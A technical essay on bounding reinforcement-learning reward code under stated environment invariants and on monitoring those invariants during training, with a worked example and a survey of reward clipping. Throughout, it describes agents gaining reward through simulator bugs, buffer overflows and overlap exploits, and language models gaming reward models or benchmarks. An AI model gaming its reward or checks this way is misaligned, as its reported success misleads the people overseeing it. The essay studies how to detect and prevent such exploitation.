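# Bounding reward functions under stated environment invariants and monitoring those invariants during training

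## Reward code, reward bounds and simulated physics

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and in robotics and many other applications a short piece of ordinary code computes it. If that code or the simulated world around the agent contains a mistake, the agent may learn to collect reward without doing the task. One possible safeguard borrows from program verification, the study of proofs about what programs can do. An engineer writes down environment invariants, which are statements about the environment that should hold at every step (solid bodies do not overlap, for instance). The engineer then proves a lower and an upper limit on the reward that hold as long as the invariants do, and has the computer check the invariants during training. A failed check suggests that the agent may be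 exploiting an error in the simulator. No published system appears to do all of this for reward code, although parts of it exist, and much of the case for combining them rests on inference.

Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, the introduction to a widely used library of training environments, describes training as a loop. The agent observes the current situation and chooses an action, the environment responds with a new situation and a reward, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. In code, each pass through the loop is a single call, `env.step(action)`, which returns the next observation, the reward and two flags that mark the end of an episode. In CartPole, the library's beginner example, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It receives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, and the episode ends when the pole falls too far or after 500 steps, so the total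 reward for an episode cannot exceed 500.

The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. Usually the sum is discounted: a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ times its face value, where γ is a number a little below 1. The value of a state s under a policy is then

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s].

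### Reward functions as code

A reward function is the code that turns a state, an action and the next state into the number the agent tries to maximize. A typical one is only a few lines long. In Gymnasium's *Pusher*, a simulated arm with seven joints has to push a cylinder to a goal, and the reward for each step is the sum of three penalties:

r = −(distance from object to goal) − 0.1 × (sum of the squared joint torques) − 0.5 × (distance from fingertip to object).

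Since every term is a penalty, the reward never rises above 0. Each of the seven torques ranges from −2 to 2, so the middle term cannot fall below −0.1 × 7 × 4 = −2.8, provided that the training code keeps the actions inside their declared range, which Gymnasium's optional ClipAction wrapper enforces. The reward code sets no lower limit on the distance terms, and the documentation lists all 23 observations as lying between minus infinity and infinity. Anyone watching the arm would expect the cylinder to stay within a metre or two of it, but that limit comes from the arm and its surroundings and isn't in the reward code.

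Language models now write a good deal of this code. The prompt in *RF-Agent* (2026), a system for designing rewards automatically, gives the model the role of "reward engineer" and shows it the signature of a Python function, `compute_reward`, that takes the positions of an object and a goal and returns a reward. Eureka, an earlier system, gives a model the environment's source code and a task description, and has it revise its reward function over repeated rounds of training. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, according to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026). Such a search can produce more reward code than anyone will read closely, which is one reason to check it automatically. Checking the code has limits, however. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that a generated reward may be implemented precisely and still be misaligned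 with the behaviour its designers wanted, for example because the variables available to it leave out something important about the task.

People make mistakes here too, and the mistakes can last for years. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, corrected several reward bugs in version 5 of its standard robotics environments and lists them in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*. One penalty, the contact cost, had always been 0. The robot had received a bonus on every step, when it should have earned it only while "healthy" (roughly, upright). Pusher had computed its two distance terms from the state before the physics step instead of after it. Researchers had used these environments in hundreds of papers, if not thousands.

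### What a reward bound is for

A reward bound is a proved lower and upper limit on the reward of one step, or on the sum over an episode. Theorists assume such limits. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward function as a map into the interval from 0 to 1, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) makes the same assumption "without loss of generality", since one can rescale any reward whose limits are known. With discount factor γ, the value of any state then lies between 0 and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. For reward code, one must first find the limits.

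Some training algorithms use reward limits directly. In *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues (2024) clip an agent's running estimate of each action's value when it falls outside known limits. The simplest version they test clips the estimate to the range from r_min/(1 − γ) to r_max/(1 − γ), where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest possible rewards and γ is the discount factor. Their own limits are tighter and vary with the state and action, and they sped up learning in simple mazes. They prove that clipping leaves the final answer unchanged, provided the limits are correct. With γ = 0.98, as in one of their mazes, an error of 1 in r_max moves the upper limit r_max/(1 − γ) by 50.

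A reward bound mainly helps engineers debug training, because a reward far above expectation often indicates a bug. The boat-racing agent in OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, for example, scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts such failures into two overlapping categories. Either the reward itself is flawed, or the reward is reasonable but the environment contains glitches or omissions that let the agent bypass the task. A flawed reward usually needs rewriting. A faulty environment needs either a bug fix or enforcement of a constraint that the designers left implicit, and an environment invariant states such a constraint explicitly. The debugging table in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists different symptoms for reward hacking, where the reward rises independently of the real measure of the task, and simulator bugs, where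 the policy finds impossible behaviour.

However, a reward bound can only catch rewards that are too large or too small. A sensible bound would have missed all of the Gymnasium bugs above, because a contact cost stuck at 0 and a standing bonus given to a fallen robot both stay within it.

### Sound analysis and its false alarms

A proof of a reward bound must account for every input the code might receive, which running the code on a large sample of inputs does not do. Patrick Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* contrasts testing, which considers a subset of a program's possible executions and so can miss errors, with sound analysis, which considers a superset. The superset includes every possible behaviour on the inputs the analysis covers, and may also include impossible ones. If nothing in it breaks the bound, no real execution on those inputs does either.

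The simplest way to get such a superset is interval arithmetic. Instead of a number, each variable carries a lowest and a highest possible value, and the analyzer pushes these pairs through the code one operation at a time:

- [x₁, x₂] + [y₁, y₂] = [x₁ + y₁, x₂ + y₂]
- [x₁, x₂] − [y₁, y₂] = [x₁ − y₂, x₂ − y₁]
- [x₁, x₂] × [y₁, y₂] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂
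- 1/[y₁, y₂] = [1/y₂, 1/y₁], as long as 0 lies outside [y₁, y₂]; if 0 lies strictly inside, the result has no finite limit on either side

Computers round their results, so a careful implementation also rounds every lower end down and every upper end up.

Suppose a gripper's reward is r = x(1 − x), where x is the opening, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The reward is highest when the gripper is half open, and its true range is 0 to 0.25. Interval arithmetic puts both x and 1 − x in [0, 1] and multiplies these intervals to get [0, 1]. If the engineer had asked for a proof that r never exceeds 0.5, the analyzer would raise a static alarm, which is a warning before training that some input could break the bound. The alarm would be false, since r never exceeds 0.25. The analyzer gets an upper bound of 1 because it treats x and 1 − x as independent, although they can't both equal 1 at the same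 time.

Splitting the range of x in half and analyzing each half separately removes this particular error. For x in [0, 0.5], the other factor lies in [0.5, 1] and the product in [0, 0.5]; for x in [0.5, 1], the product again lies in [0, 0.5]. This proves the limit of 0.5 but doubles the computation. The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs: splitting the range of each of Pusher's 23 observations in half once gives 2²³, or about 8.4 million, combinations of ranges to analyze. Analyzers have cleverer methods, but none removes every error of this kind. No program can settle every non-trivial question about the behaviour of every program, and Cousot concludes from this that any sound automatic method will raise false alarms on infinitely many correct programs.

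False static alarms can also come from missing information about the inputs, which more precise arithmetic cannot supply. Suppose the code declares x, the gripper opening, only as a floating-point number with no range. The reward x(1 − x) goes to minus infinity as x grows, so the analyzer correctly reports that it has no lower bound. If the gripper can never open past 1, the alarm is still false, because it concerns an input that cannot occur. That limit is a property of the gripper and cannot be found by analyzing the reward code, so someone has to state it as an assumption.

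The alternative is to check during training, when a monitor can read each state as the simulator produces it and doesn't need to reason about all possible inputs. Interval arithmetic was first used in this way, during a computation. Ramon Moore introduced it to bound rounding errors in scientific computing as a calculation ran, and Cousot, in *Dynamic interval analysis by abstract interpretation*, regards it as the first example of a dynamic analysis, meaning one that works on a program while it runs. A monitor covers only the states it has read, so a million steps without a violation establish nothing about the next one. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, also distinguishes formal proofs that hold for all possible trajectories from checks of one trajectory at a time. It finds that checks based on written rules are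 repeatable and take few resources once the state information is available, but that their guarantees hold only where the rules, the state estimates and the assumptions about the dynamics fit the task. That caveat applies equally to proofs made before training.

A runtime alarm is a warning during training that a stated invariant has just failed. Unlike a false static alarm, which concerns an input that never occurs, a false runtime alarm reports a real failure that did not come from simulator exploitation. Simulator exploitation, which monitoring is meant to catch, is gaining reward through behaviour that the simulator permits only because its physics or code is wrong. For example, if an invariant requires a distance to be at least 0 and the simulator returns −0.0001 m, the invariant has failed, but a tenth of a millimetre of overlap may be only numerical error. A monitor therefore normally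 has a tolerance, an amount by which the invariant may fail before the monitor reports a violation.

### One step of simulated physics

In robotics the states that reward code reads usually come from a physics simulator, which stores the position and velocity of every joint and advances them in small steps of fixed length h. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the manual of one of the standard simulators, gives the mathematics. At each step MuJoCo works out where all the bodies are and measures the signed distance between those that are close together: positive when they are apart, zero when they touch, negative when one has penetrated the other. It adds up the forces from motors, gravity, springs and so on, and solves an optimization problem to find the contact forces that push touching bodies apart. It handles the limits of joints in the same way as contacts. The forces determine the acceleration,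 and in the simplest scheme the simulator then computes

new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration,

new position = old position + h × new velocity.

MuJoCo uses soft contacts. Its equations include a term that lets a contact give way slightly under load, and according to the manual this term cannot be zero. A state in which two solid bodies overlap slightly, with a negative distance between them, is therefore valid. Genesis World, another simulator, takes the same approach. Its *Rigid constraint model* describes this as tolerating small, controlled violations in exchange for stability at large time steps.

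One step of the training loop usually covers several physics steps. Pusher runs five physics steps of 0.01 seconds for each action, so the agent acts every 0.05 seconds, and an episode of 100 actions contains 500 physics steps. A monitor that reads the state only when `env.step` returns will record one physics state in five.

### The running example

The later sections work through one small reward function. It is invented, and no benchmark uses it. A robot arm holding a 1 kg tool has to bring two parts together, and the reward for each step is

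r = 1/(d + 0.01) + 0.1v + 0.5q.

Here d is the signed gap between the two parts in metres, negative when they overlap; v is the speed of the tool in metres per second; and q is the angle of one joint in radians. The first term is meant to give a higher reward as the parts get closer, and the programmer added 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero when they touch. The other two terms add a small reward for moving quickly and for turning the joint in the positive direction. The function receives all three quantities as ordinary floating-point numbers.

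The designer has three invariants in mind:

- d ≥ 0: the parts do not overlap.
- The mechanical energy, kinetic plus potential, is at most 50 joules.
- |q| ≤ 1.2: the joint stays within its limits.

None of the three appears anywhere in the code.

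## The case for bounds that hold for every input

An engineer could try to bound this reward without using any of the three invariants. The proof would have to cover every combination of numbers that d, v and q can hold, including combinations that no working simulator would produce. In return, the bound would hold whatever went wrong in the simulator. A bug in the contact code, a time step that is too long or a move to another simulator only changes which inputs reach the reward function, and the proof covers them all. Training also needs no monitor, so nobody has to choose a tolerance or investigate alarms.

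This matters more when the inputs come from a learning agent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical agent that discovers a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in its reward function and uses it to get extremely high reward. To the agent, this is a strategy like any other. Suppose a reward bound holds only while solid bodies stay apart. An agent that learns to push them into each other has found states where the bound may fail, and it will keep returning to them if they give high reward. An unconditional bound holds in every state, including these.

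Assumptions can also be wrong from the start. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to guidance software that tried to convert a floating-point number to an integer. The number was too large, and the computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup ran the same software and failed too. Engineers had earlier found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected only four, because the computer had a workload limit of 80% and they believed the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were wrong about one of the three, and it caused the failure. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and the Board found no evidence that anyone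 had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data.

The accident is good evidence against relying on physical limits that nobody checks, but weaker evidence against stating them. The Board complained that the source code contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected, and concluded that a declared list of the unit's operating limits would have exposed the mismatch with Ariane 5.

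### The running example over all inputs

With no assumptions, the analyzer starts with d, v and q each anywhere from −∞ to ∞ and works through r = 1/(d + 0.01) + 0.1v + 0.5q:

- d + 0.01 lies in [−∞, ∞]. This interval contains 0, so the analyzer reports a possible division by zero.
- 1/(d + 0.01) therefore has no finite limit on either side.
- 0.1v and 0.5q have none either. A speed can't be negative, but nothing in the code rules out a negative v.
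- The sum lies in [−∞, ∞], so the analyzer finds no reward bound.

The function itself is unbounded on these inputs, so splitting the ranges or using a more precise analyzer would not help. At d = −0.0099 the first term is 10,000, and at d = −0.0101 it is −10,000. At d = −0.01 the denominator is exactly 0, even after rounding. In double-precision arithmetic, the nearest other value of d gives the first term a magnitude of about 5.8 × 10¹⁷. Without the first term, the reward would still be unbounded, since a speed of a million metres per second adds 100,000.

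Whether these static alarms are false depends on the simulator. A gap of −0.01 means the two parts overlap by a centimetre, which should never happen. Someone who wants an unconditional bound doesn't need to know whether the alarms are false, as long as the code is easy to change.

Tools for this kind of proof exist, but mostly for other kinds of software. In *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, the report of an October 2025 seminar, Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues call sound analysis indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems, but find that many companies rely on shallower checks. They list scripting languages such as Python, in which most reward code is written, among the newer challenges. Perhaps the closest tool is RANUM, from *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (2023). It propagates intervals through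 a neural network's operations, flags any operation that could receive an invalid input, and tries to build a test that triggers the fault. But even RANUM must be given valid ranges for the network's inputs and weights before it starts.

### Infinities and not-a-number values

A bound that holds for every input must cover the special values of floating-point arithmetic. Under the IEEE 754 standard, as Stable-Baselines3's *Dealing with NaNs and infs* explains, 1/0 gives infinity and 0/0 gives NaN ("not a number"). Plain Python stops with an error when it divides by zero, whereas NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work, by default prints a warning and continues. So at d = −0.01 the running example either halts the training run or returns an infinite reward.

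An infinite reward soon produces NaNs, because training algorithms subtract one value estimate from another and ∞ − ∞ is NaN. Almost any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so they spread, usually without a warning, until they corrupt the whole model. Stable-Baselines3, a library of training algorithms, has a wrapper that checks actions, observations and rewards for infinities and NaNs and can stop the run when it finds one. The simulator can also produce NaNs. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a system for training simulated animal bodies, ends an episode whenever the simulation state contains one.

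Simple safeguards can let NaNs through or, worse, reward them. The comparison x < y is false whenever x is NaN, so a line that returns 0 if d < 0 does not catch a NaN gap. NumPy's `minimum` and `fmin` both return the smaller of two numbers, but if one of them is NaN, `minimum` returns NaN and `fmin` returns the other number. A programmer who caps the reward with `fmin(r, 100)` therefore gives the agent 100, the highest possible reward, whenever r is NaN. A proof that treats r as a real number would miss this, because NaN lies in no interval.

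### Rewriting the code

If the analyzer cannot bound the code as written, the engineer can change it until it can. One version of the running example is

r = 1/(max(d, 0) + 0.01) + tanh(v/10) + 0.5 × min(max(q, −1.2), 1.2).

The guard max(d, 0) replaces a negative gap with 0, so the denominator is at least 0.01 and the first term lies between 0 and 100. Near 0, tanh(v/10) is almost equal to 0.1v, but it stays between −1 and 1 at any speed. The last term clamps the joint angle and lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The total therefore lies between −1.6 and 101.6, even for infinite inputs. One more line returns −1.6 if r is NaN, so the bound holds for every input. Interval arithmetic can now prove the bound in a single pass.

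Many designers already write rewards this way. The rewards in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks, lie between 0 and 1, as *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) notes. One running reward in *MIMIC-MJX* is 1 at the target speed and falls linearly to 0 at a standstill and at twice the target speed. But it is easy to add a term that is bounded only under an assumption. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* adds a penalty equal to the sum of the sizes of the agent's actions, and that penalty has a lower limit only because each action lies between −1 and 1.

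Bounded terms can also make training work better. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) trained simulated robots to reach a position and stay there, with a penalty proportional to the squared speed. When the penalty was large, rare bursts of high speed produced enormous negative returns, which the network that estimates values could not fit. In one set of runs, a two-link pendulum stayed balanced for 0.018 seconds at best. Capping the squared speed at 4 in the penalty raised this to 5.72 seconds, and the same cap raised a seven-joint arm's time on target from 0.008 to 9.46 seconds. Removing the speed penalty worked even better, giving 6.87 and 14.58 seconds. A designer who finds an unbounded term in a reward might therefore ask whether the task needs it. Sometimes a small penalty is needed. When the target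 fixed only the position and orientation of the arm's tip, the joints kept drifting, and a very small speed penalty stopped the drift.

The easiest fix is to leave the reward code alone and clip its output. Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers* include ClipReward, which clips any environment's reward to a given minimum and maximum. The wrapper acts after the reward code has run, so it can't prevent a division by zero. In plain Python the error stops the run before the wrapper can act, while with NumPy the wrapper receives infinity and turns it into the maximum.

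### What clipping hides

The table gives the reward of the running example when v and q are 0, first as originally written, then clipped to the range −100 to 100, then with the guard max(d, 0).

| Gap d | State of the parts | Original | Clipped | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | apart | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 mm | touching | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| −5 mm | overlapping | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| −9.9 mm | overlapping | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
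| −20 mm | overlapping | −100 | −100 | 100 |

After clipping, every overlap of less than a centimetre earns the same reward as perfect contact. The agent no longer gains a hundredfold by forcing the parts into each other, but it has no reason to avoid overlap, and it will probably learn to overlap the parts if that is easier than fitting them properly. The guard is worse in one respect, because it gives the same reward of 100 for overlaps of any depth, whereas the original code happened to penalize overlaps of more than a centimetre.

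The engineer also loses a useful warning sign, because a reward of 10,000 is hard to miss in a training log when the maximum should be 100, whereas a row of 100s looks like success. Both rewritten versions satisfy their reward bounds at every step, but satisfying them doesn't show whether the parts are overlapping.

A limit on each step's reward also doesn't stop an agent from gaining more reward by reaching the limit early. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and an honest policy needs 60 of them to bring the parts together. The gap stays above a centimetre during those 60 steps, so the policy earns less than 50 on each. It earns 100 on each of the other 40, for a total of less than 7,000. A policy that exploits a contact bug to jam the parts together after 10 steps earns at least 9,000. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists reward capping as a possible remedy, but warns that the cap may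 need to apply to the total instead of the reward per step. It also says that capping can stop strategies with a small chance of a huge reward, but can't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

The best reply is to write a better guard that gives no reward when d is negative. The bound still holds for every input, and the exploit no longer earns reward. However, simulators with soft contacts routinely let touching bodies overlap slightly, so this guard would also withhold the reward for ordinary contact unless the engineer allowed, say, half a millimetre of overlap. The reward code would then be checking the invariant d ≥ 0, within a tolerance, at every step, and would lack only an alert to the engineer when the check fails.

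### Clipping in practice

Deep reinforcement learning researchers adopted reward clipping to keep learning stable, not to prevent exploitation. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained the same kind of network on seven video games whose score scales differed widely. During training, it replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that one learning rate would work for all seven games. Across the 57 games that later became the standard set, top scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023).

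The 2013 paper warned that its agent could not tell large rewards from small ones. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, calls this aliasing, since rewards of 1 and 1,000 look identical to the agent even though they may come from very different states. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost is worth at least 100 points and a pellet 25, but *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports that a clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts over pellets. An agent trained on the true scores, with the learning targets rescaled instead, hunted the ghosts. That method did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games and worse on the rest. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes several later Atari agents that learned from unclipped rewards by compressing their value estimates. Clipping to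 −1, 0 and 1 is still in use, for instance in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), which trains on the clipped rewards and reports the raw game scores.

Clipping a reward changes the task, whereas clipping a value estimate, as Adamczyk and colleagues did, need not. Some bonuses are designed to sum to zero around any loop, to keep agents from gaining by going in circles. If a clip limits each bonus to ±0.3, an agent that gains 0.25 on each of two steps out and should lose 0.5 on the step back loses only 0.3, for a net gain of 0.2 per lap. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clips its bonuses for language-model agents and does not claim that they leave the best policy unchanged. It looked for agents exploiting such loops in 57,600 training episodes of simulated household tasks and found little evidence of it. Loops occurred in at most 1.5% of episodes,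 and on average the clip removed more credit than it added.

Reward limits are also common when language models are trained to write fast code for graphics processors. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) caps the speed part of its reward at 1.5, which a program reaches when it runs four times as fast as the reference. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) puts the speedup on a logarithmic scale and caps it at sixteenfold, so that a few extreme results don't dominate training. *CUDA Agent* (2026) gives fixed rewards for reaching set milestones, and found that this produced faster programs than a reward proportional to the measured speedup.

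Evidence on whether limits reduce exploitation is mixed. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model against a learned model of human preferences, which can be exploited much as reward code can. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the exploitation, but clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its mean did not. The model trained with clipping won 0% of comparisons with the model it started from, while one trained with an S-shaped function that squeezed the reward into the range 0 to 1 won 71%. One possible reason clipping failed is that the mean rises as the language model learns to exploit the reward model, and the clipping range rises with it.

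*CUDA-L1* (2025) damps sharp increases in reward, "whether legitimate or not", so that no single solution dominates training. It also has a second model check the code for cheating when the reward leaps. This check has to use the reward before damping, because damping could hide the leap.

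## The case for bounds that hold under stated invariants

An engineer can also leave the reward code alone, write down the three invariants, and prove a bound only for inputs that satisfy them. For the running example, this gives limits of −1.6 and 101.6, the same as for the rewritten code. The agent still trains on the original reward. The bound is not guaranteed on steps where an invariant fails, so something has to check the invariants during training.

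### From preconditions to contracts

Conditional proofs of this kind are almost as old as program verification. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, then R will be true when Q finishes. When a result needs no precondition, P is "true", as it is for a bound that holds on every input.

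One of Hoare's examples concerns integers that grow too large for the computer to store. Some machines stop, some return the largest number they can hold, and some wrap round to 0. If a proof relies on one of these behaviours, he argued, the programmer must list it among the preconditions, so that anyone who moves the program to another machine can find the places that depend on it. (The Ariane 5 inquiry criticised the lack of such a note.) Hoare also thought it probably better to prove conditional results and have the machine give a warning when it reaches one of its limits. Similarly, a conditional reward bound is proved on the assumption that the invariants hold, and a monitor checks them during training.

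A precondition applies once, when the program starts, but a reward function runs alongside a simulator that keeps changing the state. *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) specifies each program in a message-passing network by a pair of assertions similar to a precondition and a postcondition. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) proves safety properties of such networks by induction on the number of messages sent.

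Programs that share memory need further conditions, because one program can change a variable while another is using it. Jones's 1983 paper *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* added a rely-condition, which describes the changes a program may expect from others, and a guarantee-condition, which limits the changes it makes itself. Both compare an earlier state with a later one. For example, x′ = x means x does not change, and t′ ≤ t means t never rises. If the rely-condition fails, the specification places no limit on what the program does.

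Environment invariants can also compare two states, as in "the energy of an unpowered arm never rises". Jones requires his conditions to be transitive, meaning that if a condition holds from a first state to a second and from the second to a third, it must hold from the first to the third. Transitivity is a useful test for invariants checked by a monitor that records only one physics state in five. The energy invariant is transitive, so if it fails between two recorded states, it failed on some physics step between them. The invariant "no joint turns more than 0.01 radians" is not transitive, since a joint can turn 0.05 radians in five steps without violating the invariant on any of them.

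*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) turned these ideas into a method for everyday programming. Meyer compares a routine to a courier in Paris who must deliver a package within four hours, but only if the client pays 100 francs and the package weighs at most 5 kg. A broken precondition is a bug in the calling code, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Eiffel, the programming language Meyer designed, can check both while a program runs. Meyer also defines class invariants, which must hold whenever other code can observe an object but may fail while a routine is running. Likewise, a reward bound needs the environment invariants to hold only in the states that the reward code reads.

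Engineers later applied contracts to whole systems. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) gave a general mathematical model of contracts for systems built from components, and *Contracts for System Design*, by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, later covered the subject at book length. A basic assume-guarantee contract consists of an assumption about the inputs and a guarantee about the outputs that holds whenever the assumption does.

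### A contract for reward code

The input to a reward function is a transition (s, a, s′), made up of the state before the step, the action and the state after it. Let R be the reward function and I the set of transitions that satisfy every stated invariant. The contract is then:

for every (s, a, s′) in I, l ≤ R(s, a, s′) ≤ u.

The analyzer proves this before training, from the code and the definition of I, and doesn't need to run the simulator.

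During training, the environment produces transitions numbered from 0, each with a reward. Let k be the number of the first transition outside I. Every earlier transition is in I, so by the contract its reward lies in [l, u]. If no transition ever falls outside I, all rewards lie in [l, u].

The proof is short because it relies on the analyzer's result for the hardest step. It makes no assumptions about the policy, the learning algorithm or the probability of any state, so it holds for an agent that seeks out simulator bugs as well as for one that acts at random.

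The guarantee also helps with diagnosis. If a reward falls outside [l, u], either its transition was outside I or the analysis is wrong. The analyzer may have a bug, or the training run may be using a different version of the reward code from the one analyzed. If the monitor checked every invariant on that step and found no violation, the analysis must be wrong. Under Meyer's rule for assigning blame, a failed invariant points to the simulator, which supplies the inputs, while an out-of-bounds reward with every invariant intact points to the reward code or its proof.

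The diagnosis works only if the monitor checks the same values that the reward code reads. The old Pusher code computed its distances from the state before the physics step, so a monitor reading the state after the step would have checked different values.

A failed invariant doesn't always push the reward out of bounds. If the two parts overlapped by a metre, the first term of the running example would be 1/(−1 + 0.01), or about −1.01. With v and q at 0, the reward would still be within the bound. Watching for rewards outside the bound therefore can't replace checking the invariants.

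Under a contract about single transitions, the reward can leave [l, u] only after an invariant has failed, because the simulator must produce a bad transition before the reward code can compute a bad reward from it. A looser contract would require every reward in an episode to lie in [l, u] only if the invariants hold throughout the episode. Abadi and Lamport (1995) point out in *Conjoining Specifications* that this looser form allows a system to break its guarantee before the environment breaks the assumption, and they use a stricter form in which the guarantee can become false only after the assumption has. For example, suppose the reward leaves the bound at step 10 and an unrelated invariant fails at step 90. The episode satisfies the looser contract because the invariants did not hold throughout, even though nothing had gone wrong in the simulator by step 10.

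Contracts are easiest to reason about when the assumption is what Abadi and Lamport call a safety property, which can become false only at some particular instant. One example is that the parts never overlap. The assumption that the arm eventually comes to rest is not a safety property, so a monitor could never identify the step at which it failed.

Some reward code also keeps values between transitions. For example, it might store the smallest gap so far and reward the agent for reducing it. A single transition that violates an invariant can corrupt the stored value and make the rewards wrong for later transitions, even those that satisfy every invariant. For such code, the bound is guaranteed only until the first violation, and again after a reset clears the stored value. For code that stores nothing between transitions, the contract still covers every transition in I, including those after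 a violation.

### The running example under its invariants

With no assumptions, the analyzer found no limit on r = 1/(d + 0.01) + 0.1v + 0.5q. Starting from the three invariants, it gets:

- d ≥ 0, so d + 0.01 is at least 0.01 and the first term lies in [0, 100]. The static alarm about division by zero disappears.
- The energy is at most 50 joules and the tool weighs 1 kg, so ½v² ≤ 50. Hence v lies in [−10, 10] and 0.1v in [−1, 1].
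- |q| ≤ 1.2, so 0.5q lies in [−0.6, 0.6].
- The sum lies in [−1.6, 101.6].

The lower limit is looser than necessary, because a speed can't be negative. Adding v ≥ 0 to the invariants raises this limit to −0.6. The upper limit is exact, because d = 0, v = 10 and q = 1.2 satisfy all three invariants and give a reward of 101.6.

The energy step relies on an unstated assumption that potential energy is never negative. The invariant limits the sum of kinetic and potential energy, so it limits kinetic energy to 50 joules only if that assumption holds. If the tool could drop to a point where its potential energy was −20 joules, its kinetic energy could reach 70 joules and its speed 11.8 metres per second. The engineer should measure height h from the lowest point the tool can reach and add h ≥ 0 to the list of invariants. Attempting a proof is a good way to find such gaps, because a sound analyzer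 cannot complete the proof without the missing fact.

The invariants also exclude NaNs, as long as the monitor raises an alarm unless d ≥ 0, and not only if d < 0.

The limits are the same as for the rewritten code, but the guard in that code hides an overlap, whereas the monitor reports it.

### Allowing for the monitor's tolerance

In practice the monitor must tolerate small numerical errors. Suppose it allows 1 mm of overlap, 2% of extra energy and 0.05 radians beyond the joint limit. When the parts overlap by exactly 1 mm, the monitor raises no alarm, but the first term is 1/0.009, or 111.1, which already exceeds the proved bound of 101.6. The proof is correct, but it covers a smaller set of transitions than the monitor allows.

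The mistake violates Hoare's rules, which allow replacing a precondition only with a statement that implies it, and d ≥ −0.001 does not imply d ≥ 0. The analyzer has to use the invariants as the monitor checks them, including the tolerances.

| Invariant | Tolerance | Term | Upper limit without tolerance | Upper limit with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 0 | 1 mm | 1/(d + 0.01) | 100 | 111.11 |
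| energy ≤ 50 J | 2% | 0.1v | 1 | 1.01 |
| \|q\| ≤ 1.2 | 0.05 rad | 0.5q | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| all three | | r | 101.6 | about 112.7 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from the gap. If the monitor tolerates an overlap of e metres, the limit on the first term is 1/(0.01 − e). This limit is 101 for a tolerance of 0.1 mm, 125 for 2 mm, 200 for 5 mm and 10,000 for 9.9 mm, and at 10 mm the term has no limit.

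The programmer therefore can't choose a tolerance from the simulator alone. A tolerance of 5 mm might suit a simulator with very soft contacts, but for this reward function it doubles the upper limit. If ordinary contact in the simulator produces overlaps close to 10 mm, the programmer should change the reward code, for example by replacing 0.01 with a larger constant.

A tolerance also lets the agent earn extra reward from errors too small to trigger an alarm. An agent that holds the parts together with 1 mm of overlap earns 111.1 per step from the first term instead of 100, or about 2,200 extra over 200 steps. The new bound at least shows that such errors can add no more than about 11 per step to the best possible reward.

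### Limits on a whole episode

A limit on each reward gives a limit on the sum of the rewards. If an episode has 200 steps and no invariant fails, its total reward lies between 200 × (−1.6) = −320 and 200 × 101.6 = 20,320. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no limit on the number of steps, the discounted sum lies between 100 × (−1.6) = −160 and 100 × 101.6 = 10,160. Including the tolerances raises the two upper limits to about 22,550 and 11,275.

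Checking only the total reward could miss a large violation of the single-step limit. Suppose an agent earns 20 on each of 199 steps and 10,000 on the remaining step, by forcing the parts 9.9 mm into each other. Its total is 13,980, well below the limit of 20,320, although that one reward was almost a hundred times the limit for a single step.

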